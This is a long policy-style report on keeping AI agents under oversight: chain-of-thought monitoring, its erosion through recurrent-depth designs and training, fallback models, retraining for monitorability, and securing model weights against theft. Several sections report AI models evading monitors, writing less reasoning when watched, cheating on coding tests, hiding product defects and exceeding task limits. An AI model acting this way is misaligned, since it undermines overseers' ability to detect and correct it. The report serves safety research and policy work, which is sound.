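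Their report, published in May, divides what an overseer can examine into four parts: a model's internal activity, its chain of thought, its actions, and its messages to other AI systems. The chain of thought is currently the most informative, but it is under heavy pressure. Without it, a monitor would have to judge agents mainly by their actions.

Taylor and colleagues call monitoring of actions alone a floor for oversight. It works when an action is obviously harmful, such as copying a password file to an outside server, but less well when the harm depends on the action's purpose, as with a small change to research code. The experts disagreed about whether monitoring actions would be enough to prevent harm if a company could also block or undo them. If so, trusted monitoring could still work without readable reasoning. If not, a company would need stronger evidence that the agent itself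 was aligned.

Changes in how agents store memories could also make logs less useful. Today's agents mostly store notes and exchange messages in text. Future systems might store memories as lists of numbers that people cannot read, or change their own weights between sessions. A company could then have a complete log that it cannot understand.

Detectors that inspect a model's internal activity may fill part of the gap. Simple ones are entering regular use, including as the first stage of OpenAI's system. But Taylor and colleagues do not think the more advanced methods are ready for broad use where safety depends on them. Developers might also train models to be better monitors or to report their own misbehavior. Most of that work is at an early stage, and the experts disagreed about whether such training would work reliably in real use.

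These conclusions are based on judgment rather than measurement. The likelihood ratings apply only to the period before AI can do all of AI research, and the experts did not necessarily endorse the recommendations. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* finds that existing techniques largely work well on today's systems, but warns that developers do not routinely track many of the properties these techniques depend on, so some of the loss of oversight could go unnoticed. A company that tested its trusted monitor on every new model would be more likely to notice the loss in time.

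### Which costs would last

After an incident, companies accept the compute cost most easily. OpenAI told reporters it would not pass the cost of its new monitoring directly to customers. Executives will also accept a pause while engineers connect unmonitored systems, and reassign staff to review alerts.

Compute may also be the main lasting cost. Once a monitor is running, nobody has to reapprove it daily, and cheaper models should make it less expensive to run. OpenAI's coverage was still growing four months after the break-in, but the September escape had renewed the pressure during that time, so this is weak evidence about whether monitoring would last through a year without incidents.

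A company would probably drop delays first, because they annoy employees every day, while the harm they prevent is rare and hard to see. OpenAI's monitor for long-running agents was deliberately cautious at first, and within weeks the company was tuning it to interrupt people less. OpenAI says this didn't weaken the safeguards, and fewer false alarms are an improvement. But when employees complain about interruptions, the easiest remedy is to slightly raise the threshold for interrupting them.

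Other obvious targets for savings are reviewers who find nothing for months, random samples of activity that no detector has flagged, and an old model kept running only to monitor newer ones. Cutting any of these saves money immediately, but the company may not notice the loss of oversight until the next incident.

Competition adds to the temptation. AINews reports that OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In August 2026, while OpenAI was taking on its new monitoring overhead, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. In September, OpenAI's head of alignment research, Kai Chen, said the industry had not solved monitoring or alignment well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full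 speed, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

A company that wants monitoring to continue after the initial alarm fades could set minimum standards while support is high. These could cover the share of unflagged activity that people must sample, the longest time an alert may wait for review, and the number of trained reviewers on duty. Publishing the results would let outsiders notice if the company stopped meeting any of these standards.

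## Can readable AI reasoning be restored in an emergency, or must it be preserved now?

An AI company can probably restore readable reasoning if its model still needs to reason in writing but has learned to write vaguely or misleadingly. Restoring it is much harder once a model can do most of its reasoning without writing, because that ability comes from the model's design and early training. The company would then have to go back to an older model or train a new one. By late 2026, OpenAI had found signs of both problems in its own models.

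### Why hard tasks have needed written reasoning

Nearly all leading models are transformers, which pass information up through a stack of layers and produce one token at the top. Current ones have roughly 100 layers, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*. If a problem takes more steps in a row than the stack can perform, the model writes down an intermediate result and reads it back in at the bottom. If each layer performs one step, a 100-layer model needs at least 100 passes to solve a problem that takes 10,000 steps, and only written text can carry its results from the top of the stack back to the bottom.

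Developers adopted readable reasoning because it made models more capable, and the safety benefit was accidental. The call to preserve it dates to July 2025, when researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organizations published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025). They argued that the most serious harms, such as a model secretly copying its own weights, probably take a lot of planning, some of which would have to appear in the model's written reasoning. People can usually read this text because models first learn language from human writing.

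The paper distinguishes reasoning that a model must write out to complete a task from reasoning that it writes out by habit. On easier tasks, the reasoning is often just habit. A monitor can still catch misbehavior by reading it, but a model trying to hide misbehavior could stop writing it out. Even on a hard task, the model might write down only the harmless part of its reasoning.

Korbak and colleagues also listed ways developers could lose readable reasoning. If they reward only correct answers for long enough, the text may drift away from ordinary English. They could also lose it by rewarding the reasoning itself for being short or inoffensive. Training a model's final answers to look good can have a weaker version of the same effect, because the same weights produce both the answers and the reasoning. A new architecture could let a model think in lists of numbers instead of words, which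 researchers call latent reasoning or, informally, "neuralese".

Companies sometimes apply such pressure by mistake. OpenAI and Anthropic both found that they had accidentally graded their models' reasoning during training. OpenAI concluded that its mistake had probably done little damage, and built a system to detect such errors. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* found OpenAI's evidence mostly convincing and estimated that it relieved about 80 percent of the reviewer's added concern.

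### How the measurements changed in 2026

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) used an AI model to score reasoning on legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains every step needed to reach the answer). It graded five models from 2025 on hard problems they had solved. The lowest scores were 97 percent for legibility and 95 percent for coverage, though the models had no reason to hide anything.

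Another measure, controllability, is more closely related to the worry that a model could hide its plans. It is the share of cases in which a model can follow an instruction about its own reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding a certain word. A model that can't do this would probably also struggle to keep a plan out of its reasoning.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported results from more than 13,000 such tasks, on which current frontier models succeeded between 0.1 and 15.4 percent of the time. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes how GPT-5.2, told not to write "XOR", used it several times, noted the mistake, then used it four more times. OpenAI found the low scores reassuring but did not know why they were low or whether they would last. It therefore treated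 controllability as an early warning sign and promised to report it for future models.

The warning came within six months. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, GPT-6 Astra followed the instructions in 60.9 percent of cases. The rate was 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5 Thinking, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, which reports on Astra's system card.

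Writing in lowercase is very different from concealing an attack. Inc. Russia reports that in some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading a monitor. But tests closer to real evasion also gave bad results. When researchers told Astra that they were monitoring its reasoning, it sometimes wrote far less. In some successful simulated attacks, it wrote no reasoning and just used its tools. According to the system card for its successor, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the newer model was even better at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests.

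Readable reasoning may also mislead a monitor. In a simulation by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), GPT-6.2 Astra checked records in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. It missed 19 percent of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51 percent when it also saw the full reasoning, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). The system card does not explain the difference or give the number of records. AISI suspects that models from the same family share blind spots, which is another argument for the independent monitors that companies have been slow to use. OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's models, so AISI could not check whether a competitor's model did better.

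The reasoning was still useful in other AISI simulations, where Astra completed an attack on outside software projects in 29.2 percent of runs. Astra often wrote that its task had limits before exceeding them, so a monitor reading its reasoning would have had good evidence that it was doing so.

### The dispute over Astra's design

On September 1, 2026, The Information reported that Astra used "recurrent depth", a design that passes information through some of a model's layers more than once before the model writes anything. For example, a 100-layer model that runs half its layers three times does 200 layers of work per token. The developer gets the depth of a larger model without storing more weights. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, connects the design to cost, since many businesses were complaining about the price of the best models.

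Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, said the company had apparently crossed one of the industry's few red lines.

*What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny that Astra used recurrence. He replied that the company cared deeply about monitoring its models' reasoning and that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". GPT-4, from 2023, could do little in a single pass. In the earlier example, doubling the depth from 100 layers to 200 cuts the minimum number of passes from 100 to 50. The deeper model still has to write a good deal on hard problems, but it no longer needs to write anything for problems of up to 200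 steps.

The critics worried mostly about what would follow Astra's release. Several told Kahn that Astra itself might remain fairly readable, but that releasing it would normalize the technique and competitors would take it further. Some thought no company should give up any monitorability for performance, because a small first step makes the next one easier to justify.

As Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Pachocki and Greenblatt both signed the 2025 paper. It suggested that a developer consider whether to go ahead with an architecture that makes reasoning hard to monitor, and explain its decision in the system card if it released the model. OpenAI did disclose that its ability to monitor Astra had "decreased", according to Mint's *Caution*.

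Pachocki also predicted that monitoring would get harder for reasons unrelated to architecture, and the figures support this. Controllability rose almost tenfold between GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol, before anyone reported a change in design. However, the critics had good reason to worry about precedent, because outsiders had only one number from a social media post to go on, and no rule prevented the next model from doubling the depth again.

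### Causes that a new architecture does not explain

In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how a model's design and training affect two warning signs: controllability and how well the model solves problems without writing any reasoning.

Some architecture changes improved unwritten reasoning, but so did ordinary progress in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers measure this progress by perplexity, which is roughly how poorly the model predicts the next word. Models with lower perplexity could do more without writing. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could both increase controllability. OpenAI calls these signs imperfect but expects its models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

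The finding on reinforcement learning differs from OpenAI's result in March, when such training cut one small open model's controllability by more than a factor of ten. The training in that experiment used only mathematics, while a frontier model's training is much more varied. The differing results are a good reason not to assume that findings from small models will hold for large ones.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that better pretraining leads to better unwritten reasoning. This is awkward for anyone who wants to protect readable reasoning by banning certain designs. Almost every developer tries to lower perplexity, and a company that stopped trying would have to give up much of its progress.

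AISI has found a similar trend in pre-release testing of models from more than one developer. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected when it published its warning in May.

Some monitoring would still be possible without readable text. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, trained small models to answer math and common-sense questions, some with written reasoning and some with latent reasoning. They tried to detect when a model had relied on a hint in the question. Detectors that read the models' internal activity worked fairly consistently for both kinds. Monitor performance depended more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether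 the model reasoned in words. But these models had about a billion weights and solved short problems. A detector also has to learn from labeled examples of the behavior it looks for, whereas someone reading plain text can notice a problem nobody had anticipated.

### The monitorability tax

A company can often choose between a large model that reasons briefly and a smaller one that reasons at length. Earlier OpenAI research, which Inc. Russia summarizes, found that the smaller model can sometimes match the larger one's results and is easier to monitor. But it uses more compute, and this extra compute is called a monitorability tax.

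As a made-up example, suppose the large model uses 4 units of compute per token and solves a problem in 1,000 tokens, for a total of 4,000 units. The small model uses 1 unit per token but needs 5,000 tokens, for a total of 5,000 units. The tax is then 25 percent, slightly more than OpenAI's overhead for monitoring. Each answer may also take longer, because the small model generates five times as many tokens.

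In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, to reason more briefly. On hard science questions, its average reasoning fell from about 71 sentences to 24, and its readability score (a combination of legibility and coverage, out of 4) fell from 3.79 to 3.48. They then recovered a little over half of the lost readability, which lengthened the reasoning by about 44 percent, to about 35 sentences, half the original length.

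These figures come from one model on one kind of problem, so the tax at a frontier developer could be quite different. It will also probably rise. If better pretraining lets a large model solve more problems with little written reasoning, a smaller model that writes out all its reasoning becomes more expensive by comparison.

### A limit on architectures

A norm or law could limit how much thinking a model may do between pieces of readable text. Redwood Research proposes measuring this with "opaque serial depth", an idea from Google DeepMind. This is roughly the longest chain of computing steps that a model can perform without passing through readable text. Companies would work with outside evaluators to publish verified reports on the depth of all their near-frontier models, so Pachocki's "factor of two" would be checked.

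Companies could start reporting within months. Evaluators would need confidential access to each design but would not need to publish it. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by Delaney, Guest and Araujo, gives legislators a starting point.

A binding limit needs more work, since someone has to choose the number and decide how to treat models already in use. It also has to cover every major developer, because recurrent depth makes models cheaper and a company that gave it up alone would lose customers. A limit adopted only after an incident would not make the reasoning of models already running any easier to read. Each developer with a model over the limit would have to design and train a replacement, which would probably take most of a year.

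Even a strict limit would only slow the loss of readable reasoning, because pretraining and reinforcement learning would still make reasoning less readable. Korbak and colleagues also warned against protecting readable reasoning unconditionally. Training a model's reasoning directly might one day make the model much safer, and a rigid rule could prevent that. A rule that requires disclosure and sets a maximum depth avoids most of this problem because it does not restrict training methods.

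### A readable model kept as a fallback

A company could instead keep an older model with more readable reasoning ready to take over its most sensitive work. Similarly, the 2025 paper suggests that if a model's reasoning becomes harder to monitor during training, the developer can return to a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved earlier in the same training run.

Storing a model's weights costs almost nothing. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary drive, although the company has to guard every extra copy. Keeping the model usable is more work. Engineers have to make sure it runs on current computers and with the company's current agent software, and that its safeguards still stop known attacks. They also need a plan for finding enough computing power at short notice. A company that did all this could switch within days, while one that had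 only saved the weights might need a month or two.

At OpenAI, GPT-5.5 Thinking would be an obvious candidate for a fallback because its controllability is 1.7 percent. It also never completed the simulated attack on outside software projects, although AISI ran fewer tests on it. A company that keeps an old model as a trusted monitor could also use it as a fallback, and so maintain one model for both jobs.

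The fallback becomes less attractive as it ages. After a serious incident, a company might accept a few weeks on a model six months behind its best, but it would be much less willing to go back two years, especially if competitors kept using their newest models. Ideally, the company would replace the fallback whenever it trained a better model that passed the same readability tests, but it can't do this if newer models keep failing them. A limit on architectures would make preparing a fallback more valuable, because later models would be more likely to pass.

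### Retraining to recover monitorability

Retraining is the only one of these preparations that tries to repair the model a company already has. Anwar and colleagues added a final stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the answer. The model makes several attempts at each question. The training software then compares how likely each answer is after its own reasoning with how likely it would be, on average, after the reasoning from all the attempts:

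reward = [log P(answer after its own reasoning) − log (average P(answer after each attempt's reasoning))] ÷ length of the answer

If the reasoning has no effect on the answer, the two terms are equal and the reward is zero. Suppose there are four attempts, and a one-token answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after the reasoning from each of the other three. The average probability is 0.35, so the reward is log(0.8 ÷ 0.35), or about 0.83.

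A model could also earn this reward by inventing a private code that links its reasoning to its answers. The method discourages this by penalizing the model for changing which answer follows from a given piece of reasoning. It also concentrates on the least informative reasoning, so the model can't earn the reward just by improving reasoning that was already clear. The model gets no feedback on what a monitor would object to, so it has no particular monitor to learn to evade.

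The researchers tried this on models whose reasoning they had deliberately made worse:

| What made the reasoning worse | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for brief reasoning | Readability of 3.48 out of 4, down from 3.79 | 56% of the loss recovered |
| Training to cheat on coding tests while evading a monitor | Cheated in 86% of attempts; monitor caught 1% of the cheating | Cheated in 27%; monitor caught 37% |
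| Documents that taught a customer service model to hide product defects and warned it about a monitor | Denied defects in 56% of cases; monitor caught 40% of the denials | Denied defects in 25%; monitor caught 93% |

Multiplying the figures in each row gives the rate of undetected misbehavior. Undetected cheating fell from about 85 percent of attempts to 17 percent, and undetected denials fell from about 34 percent of cases to 2 percent.

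These are good results for a new method, but the paper overstates them when it claims to recover most or all of the lost monitorability. After the training for brevity, the model regained 42 percent of the loss on a broad knowledge test and 24 percent on competition mathematics. The monitor still missed nearly two thirds of the remaining cheating.

Much of the gain on the coding tests came from the model cheating less rather than admitting to it more often. The drop in cheating is welcome, but it makes the results harder to apply to a model that is determined to misbehave. The study did not test whether the recovery survives further training, or whether the method works on faults that arise naturally in stronger models.

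All these models were also ordinary transformers that still needed to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. Retraining can make such a model write more honestly or more fully, but there is no obvious way for it to make a model depend on its writing if the model can reach the same answer without it. *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* proposes restoring that dependence by training a model to stop partway through its layers when the next token is easy to predict, which would leave less room for hidden reasoning. The project was at an early stage, and its researchers were looking for collaborators.

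### Lead times and likely triggers

The estimates below are rough judgments, because no frontier developer has published an attempt at any of these.

| Preparation | Lead time if work starts after the event | Lead time if prepared | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on architectures | 9 to 18 months, including training a new model | None for models that already comply | A cheaper design given up |
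| Readable fallback model | 1 to 2 months if the company saved the weights | Days | Upkeep, and weaker performance while in use |
| Retraining | 6 months or more, and it may fail | 3 to 8 weeks for each model | Longer reasoning, so more compute |

Only the fallback model would reliably be ready within a few weeks, and only if someone had kept it in working order. Retraining might be ready in time if the company had already tested the method on its own models. A limit on architectures would help with the models involved in the event only if it was in place beforehand.

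An incident that a company could not explain would be the most likely reason for it to pay for a fallback or for retraining. If an agent did damage like that of the Hugging Face break-in while writing down almost none of its reasoning, executives would not know whether the model had been careless or scheming. They would have good reason to move sensitive work to a model whose reasoning they could read, and customers and regulators would probably insist on an explanation.

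Criticism alone seems too weak to trigger a return to readable reasoning. After the dispute in September, OpenAI still released Astra, and in November it released a successor that was better at evading monitoring. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI did postpone another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to have more time to meet its safety criteria, but does not connect the delay to readable reasoning.

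Companies are unlikely to accept a limit on architectures unless a law or agreement also binds their competitors. The limit could be part of a wider deal like the one Pachocki suggested in November, when he called for holding back the most powerful systems until developers can reliably control them. A theft of model weights would probably not lead anyone to adopt such a limit, because readable reasoning does little to prevent theft.

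A bad test result could also be a trigger, and it would come before any harm. The company would have to decide in advance which score is too low and what it will do in response. Astra's 60.9 percent was the kind of result OpenAI had said in March it would watch for, but OpenAI had not committed to any response. Outsiders would also need comparable figures from every developer. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four: how natural the reasoning is, how faithfully it reflects the model's thinking, how often a monitor detects misbehavior, and how much reading the reasoning improves detection. It reviewed disclosures from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and found that none of the three companies covered all four.

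## How long would it take to protect model weights against the most capable attackers?

Protecting model weights against the most capable states would take years, because it requires new buildings and new kinds of chips. The group with the most detailed plan began in 2025 and is aiming for 2028 or 2029. A company can make theft harder within days by closing accounts and cutting network connections, but those steps would be less reliable against an intelligence agency than against a criminal.

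Monitoring and readable reasoning protect people only from the copies of a model that the developer runs. A thief can run a stolen copy without monitors, retrain it to ignore its safeguards, and keep using it while the developer pauses. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) compares the $78 million of computing that GPT-4's training reportedly took with the cost of running a model, which it estimates at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Someone who has the weights needs only computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which the weights may reveal. A criminal gang might still struggle to find enough chips to run many copies of a frontier model, but a large state would not.

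The size of the weights makes them easier to protect. They fill terabytes, so nobody can memorize them or pass them on in conversation, and copying them out unnoticed is difficult, according to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a study by the think tank IAPS. The techniques behind a model are much harder to protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them.

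### RAND's five levels

RAND defines each security level by the attackers it should usually stop. Each level also includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks with no particular target | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security tests |
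| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but hinders copying |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | Most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

The number of independent layers of defense rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. RAND's researchers interviewed about 30 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to an armed break-in. Money spent against one kind of attack does not make up for neglecting another. For example, an attacker who finds a forgotten copy of the weights on a poorly protected server can bypass all the other defenses.

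The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the higher levels. A few thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. RAND defines SL5 as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations. A company could therefore spend years building such a system and still not know whether it works.

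The most detailed plan for SL5 is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026), a draft written for the SL5 Task Force. This nonprofit group consulted security executives from Anthropic and OpenAI, among others. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 specialists, several years and a budget of up to $1 billion. It covers only the measures that companies must plan years ahead, and the group expects to revise it heavily.

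### Access and outgoing data

Thiergart and colleagues would keep the weights in "weight enclaves", sealed sections of a network that has no connection to the outside world. Sensitive operations on the weights would need two people's approval, and the enclave would run only code that staff had tested and signed.

RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others called such a limit unnecessary or unworkable. A narrow software interface eases the conflict because it lets researchers query or train a model without being able to copy its weights.

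Closing accounts takes hours or days. After the July break-in, OpenAI locked the weights of the model responsible, according to SMARTmania's *Šéf Anthropicu varuje*. Rebuilding research tools around a narrow interface probably takes months, and afterwards researchers would work more slowly. Thiergart and colleagues ban interactive coding inside the enclave, so someone studying a model's internals would have to submit each new program for checking instead of trying out ideas at the keyboard. But they allow AI models to run experiments elsewhere on the isolated network without full human review, which would reduce the delay for automated research.

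A physical limit on outgoing data slows down a thief who has beaten every other defense. The calculation is simple:

time to copy the weights = size of the weights ÷ outgoing data rate

A model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, a thief could copy it in about four and a half hours. At one megabit per second, copying would take about 185 days, or 46 if the thief first compressed the weights to a quarter of their size.

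At one megabit per second, an enclave can send out roughly 30,000 tokens of text each second, enough for about 600 agents that each write 50 tokens a second. A developer running many thousands of agents would soon hit the limit. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving capacity by removing a model's reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave. A developer that did this would have to run its chain-of-thought monitors inside the enclave too.

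RAND's experts also disagreed about these limits. Some considered them extremely useful and cheap, while others expected them to fail and severely harm legitimate work. The burden depends largely on where the company trains its models. In the draft standard, each enclave occupies a single site and has no direct network link to any other, so large transfers have to travel on encrypted drives. That might rule out training one model across several data centers, unless engineers could combine the sites' work, for example by carrying drives between them once a day. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, a summary of draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST, describes the weakness that the ban on direct links addresses, which is that attackers could intercept traffic between sites that train a model together.

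### Chips, staff and buildings

Encrypting stored weights is routine, but a chip has to decrypt them to use them. Confidential computing keeps them encrypted until they are inside a protected part of the processor, so an intruder who controls the rest of the machine cannot read them. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, although it was not ready for production use in mid-2024.

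Thiergart and colleagues still find gaps. Some protections on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the ordinary processor beside the chip, and commercial designs are not meant to withstand physical attacks. An intruder might also combine permitted operations to leak the weights. Preventing that could mean restricting the chips to programs that engineers have verified in advance, which would make new kinds of experiments harder to run.

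Chipmakers have to include such features before they finalize a design, so a developer that wants them must negotiate years before it buys the chips. An emergency budget will not speed this up much.

Vetting staff takes less engineering but raises legal problems. The draft sorts jobs into five levels of sensitivity. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modeled on the one for US government clearances. People in the most sensitive jobs also do interviews, give references and accept restrictions that apply after they leave. Only people at the highest level may enter the secure areas without an escort, and two of them must always be present, so if few employees qualify, everyone else has to wait until they are available.

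Private companies also cannot vet people as thoroughly as a government can, so Thiergart and colleagues suggest that developers may need classified contracts or new laws. Federal and California law forbid OpenAI from turning people away because of their nationality, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024), and policy researchers say that losing foreign talent could seriously slow American AI work.

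Sorting people by who may use a model is hard at short notice. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep all non-Americans, including those on its staff, away from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching both models off, according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump has cut off access to the world’s best AI model*. Customers were probably harder to sort than staff, but a company that had already separated its staff by level of access might have kept such models running for some internal work.

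The buildings would resemble the rooms in which American officials read secret intelligence, with unbroken walls, no windows, double-door entrances, and no phones, cameras or wireless devices. Computers leak information through electromagnetic signals, so racks that hold the weights would need shielding that weakens those signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion. Current data center standards rarely recommend enough of this shielding outside classified sites, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*.

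Researchers in these buildings could not search the web or join a video call with colleagues outside. New training data would stay in a separate area until software, and sometimes people, had checked it for hidden attacks. Nobody yet knows how to make these checks reliable against a skilled attacker.

A developer also could not serve the public from a fully isolated network. RAND exempts models in public use from full isolation and calls for new hardware to protect them. For now, SL5 suits models that a company keeps for its own research. The Task Force is mainly concerned with these models because it expects the most valuable use of AI to be automating AI research inside the company.

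The lead times below are rough judgments, since nobody has built all of this for a frontier developer.

| Component | Possible in days or weeks | Takes longer | Main cost to research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Closing accounts, requiring two approvals | Months: rebuilding tools around a narrow interface | Waiting for approvals and code checks |
| Outgoing data | Software limits, unplugging some connections | Months for hardware limits; a year or more to redesign training across sites | Fewer agents, less flexible training |
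| Encryption in use | Turning on what existing chips offer | Years: new chips | Fewer kinds of experiments |
| Staff | Escorts, searches for hidden devices | Months for vetting; years if it needs a new law | Slower hiring, scarce authorized staff |
| Facilities | Guards, bans on personal devices | Years: shielded, isolated sites | No internet, work only on site |

### How secure the companies are now

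Developers rarely say which of RAND's security levels they meet. *Security*, a 2025 talk on protecting data centers and weights, notes that this information is not public. Anthropic's labels can mislead, because ASL-3 is a level in the company's safety policy and does not mean RAND's SL3.

The available evidence suggests no developer was close to SL5 in 2026. RAND had judged it impossible in 2024, and the Task Force was still drafting the SL5 requirements two years later. Even SL3 lacked a settled standard. The agenda for NIST's (2026) July workshop lists talks on a RAND standard for SL3, the SL5 draft, and a data center framework from CAISI, the government's center for testing AI.

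Anthropic has published the most about its recent security improvements. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that by late November the company had set up highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, and planned to move more research into similar environments. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and was replacing outside software with its own, partly written by Claude. It delayed its next training run partly to continue this work.

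The figure of 18,000 is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were or how many remain. Amodei called it typical of what AI tools were finding across the industry, so other developers probably have thousands of similar flaws, which attackers with similar tools can look for. The figure also suggests that AI can shorten the software part of the work, though it will do less to shorten the time it takes to manufacture a chip or shield a building.

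On September 30, a specialist team searching an executive conference room at OpenAI found a recording device plugged into the back of a television. The FBI arrested one of the company's engineers on October 9. Searchers found a similar recorder and the engineer's identification in an unattended bag, and prosecutors allege that the engineer planned to place more devices, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The engineer pleaded not guilty. OpenAI reported no sign that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

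A microphone cannot record terabytes of weights, so this case mainly concerns the techniques behind the models. It is also some evidence that searching offices for hidden devices works, and companies can adopt this measure quickly. Anthropic had announced such searches in 2024, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*, and RAND recommends them from SL3 upwards. OpenAI's search found the device within days of its installation. However, the conference room had no security camera when someone plugged the device in, and the engineer had worked at the company for more than a year, according to Daily Pakistan's *Saudi Engineer faces up to 5 Years in Jail* (2026).

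RAND's scheme puts protection against insiders at SL3, two levels below protection against the most capable attackers. Companies still have ordinary security work to finish, and much of it does not require new chips or buildings.

### Building early or waiting

Some people who want SL5 eventually would still wait until AI models greatly speed up AI research, perhaps tenfold. Until then, they argue, SL5 would slow research too much to be worth it. A theft would also do less damage today. American models are generally six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so a stolen model would save a Chinese developer roughly that much time. A model that could do most AI research by itself would be far more valuable, since the thief could use it to build the next one.

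*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) replies that security "can't be bolted on later", because essential infrastructure takes years to build and chip designs cannot be changed quickly. The Task Force started in March 2025 and is aiming for 2028 or 2029. Even that may be too late, since Amodei wrote in January 2026 that AI might be only one or two years from building its next generation by itself, and OpenAI expects automated researchers by 2028. A company that started only when its models had sped up research tenfold would train several more generations of models before its secure buildings were ready.

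The two sides are mostly talking about different things. Building secure sites and chips takes money, while working under the strictest rules slows research. The Task Force wants developers to build the sites and chips now and be able to adopt the full rules within six months of deciding to. If the rules slowed research by 20 percent (an invented figure), following them for three years would set a developer back about seven months, while following them for six months would set it back about five weeks. A company with a lead of several months might accept the shorter delay.

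A weakness of this plan is that a building that has operated for years under looser rules may already contain a hidden device or a tampered chip, which new rules would not remove. Supplier checks and equipment inspections therefore have to start on the first day, even if researchers keep their phones and internet access for now.

Money is the other obstacle, because a developer that builds for SL5 years early gets little commercial return. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, proposes a national effort. Public money would make sense because a foreign state's theft of the weights would harm far more people than the developer's shareholders.

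The case for building early is stronger, because building too soon wastes money, while building too late leaves a company's most dangerous models for years in facilities that a determined state can probably enter. That judgment would change if RAND's most pessimistic experts were right that even a finished SL5 would barely slow such an attacker.

### Why theft is a poor trigger

A developer cannot recall stolen model weights, so new security can protect only later models. If a company trains a new frontier model every six months and needs three years to build secure facilities, it will train about six more models in the old facilities.

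The company may also learn of the theft late or never. RAND reports that most advanced groups that break into networks go undiscovered for years. Many of its national security experts said that the vast majority of sophisticated state attacks they know about never become public.

Even a theft that the company discovers may change little. In early 2023, a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems and stole details about the design of its technology, but did not get into the systems where it builds its models. Executives told employees and the board that April. They did not tell the FBI or the public, because no customer information had been stolen and they believed the hacker was a private individual. The public learned of the break-in from press reports in July 2024. Until then, other developers had no chance to learn from it, whatever OpenAI itself improved.

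Once a company finds an intruder, it has to decide quickly whether to shut down a cluster. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that the value of the lost computing time makes this decision harder. A rehearsed procedure would help, and a company could write and practice one within weeks.

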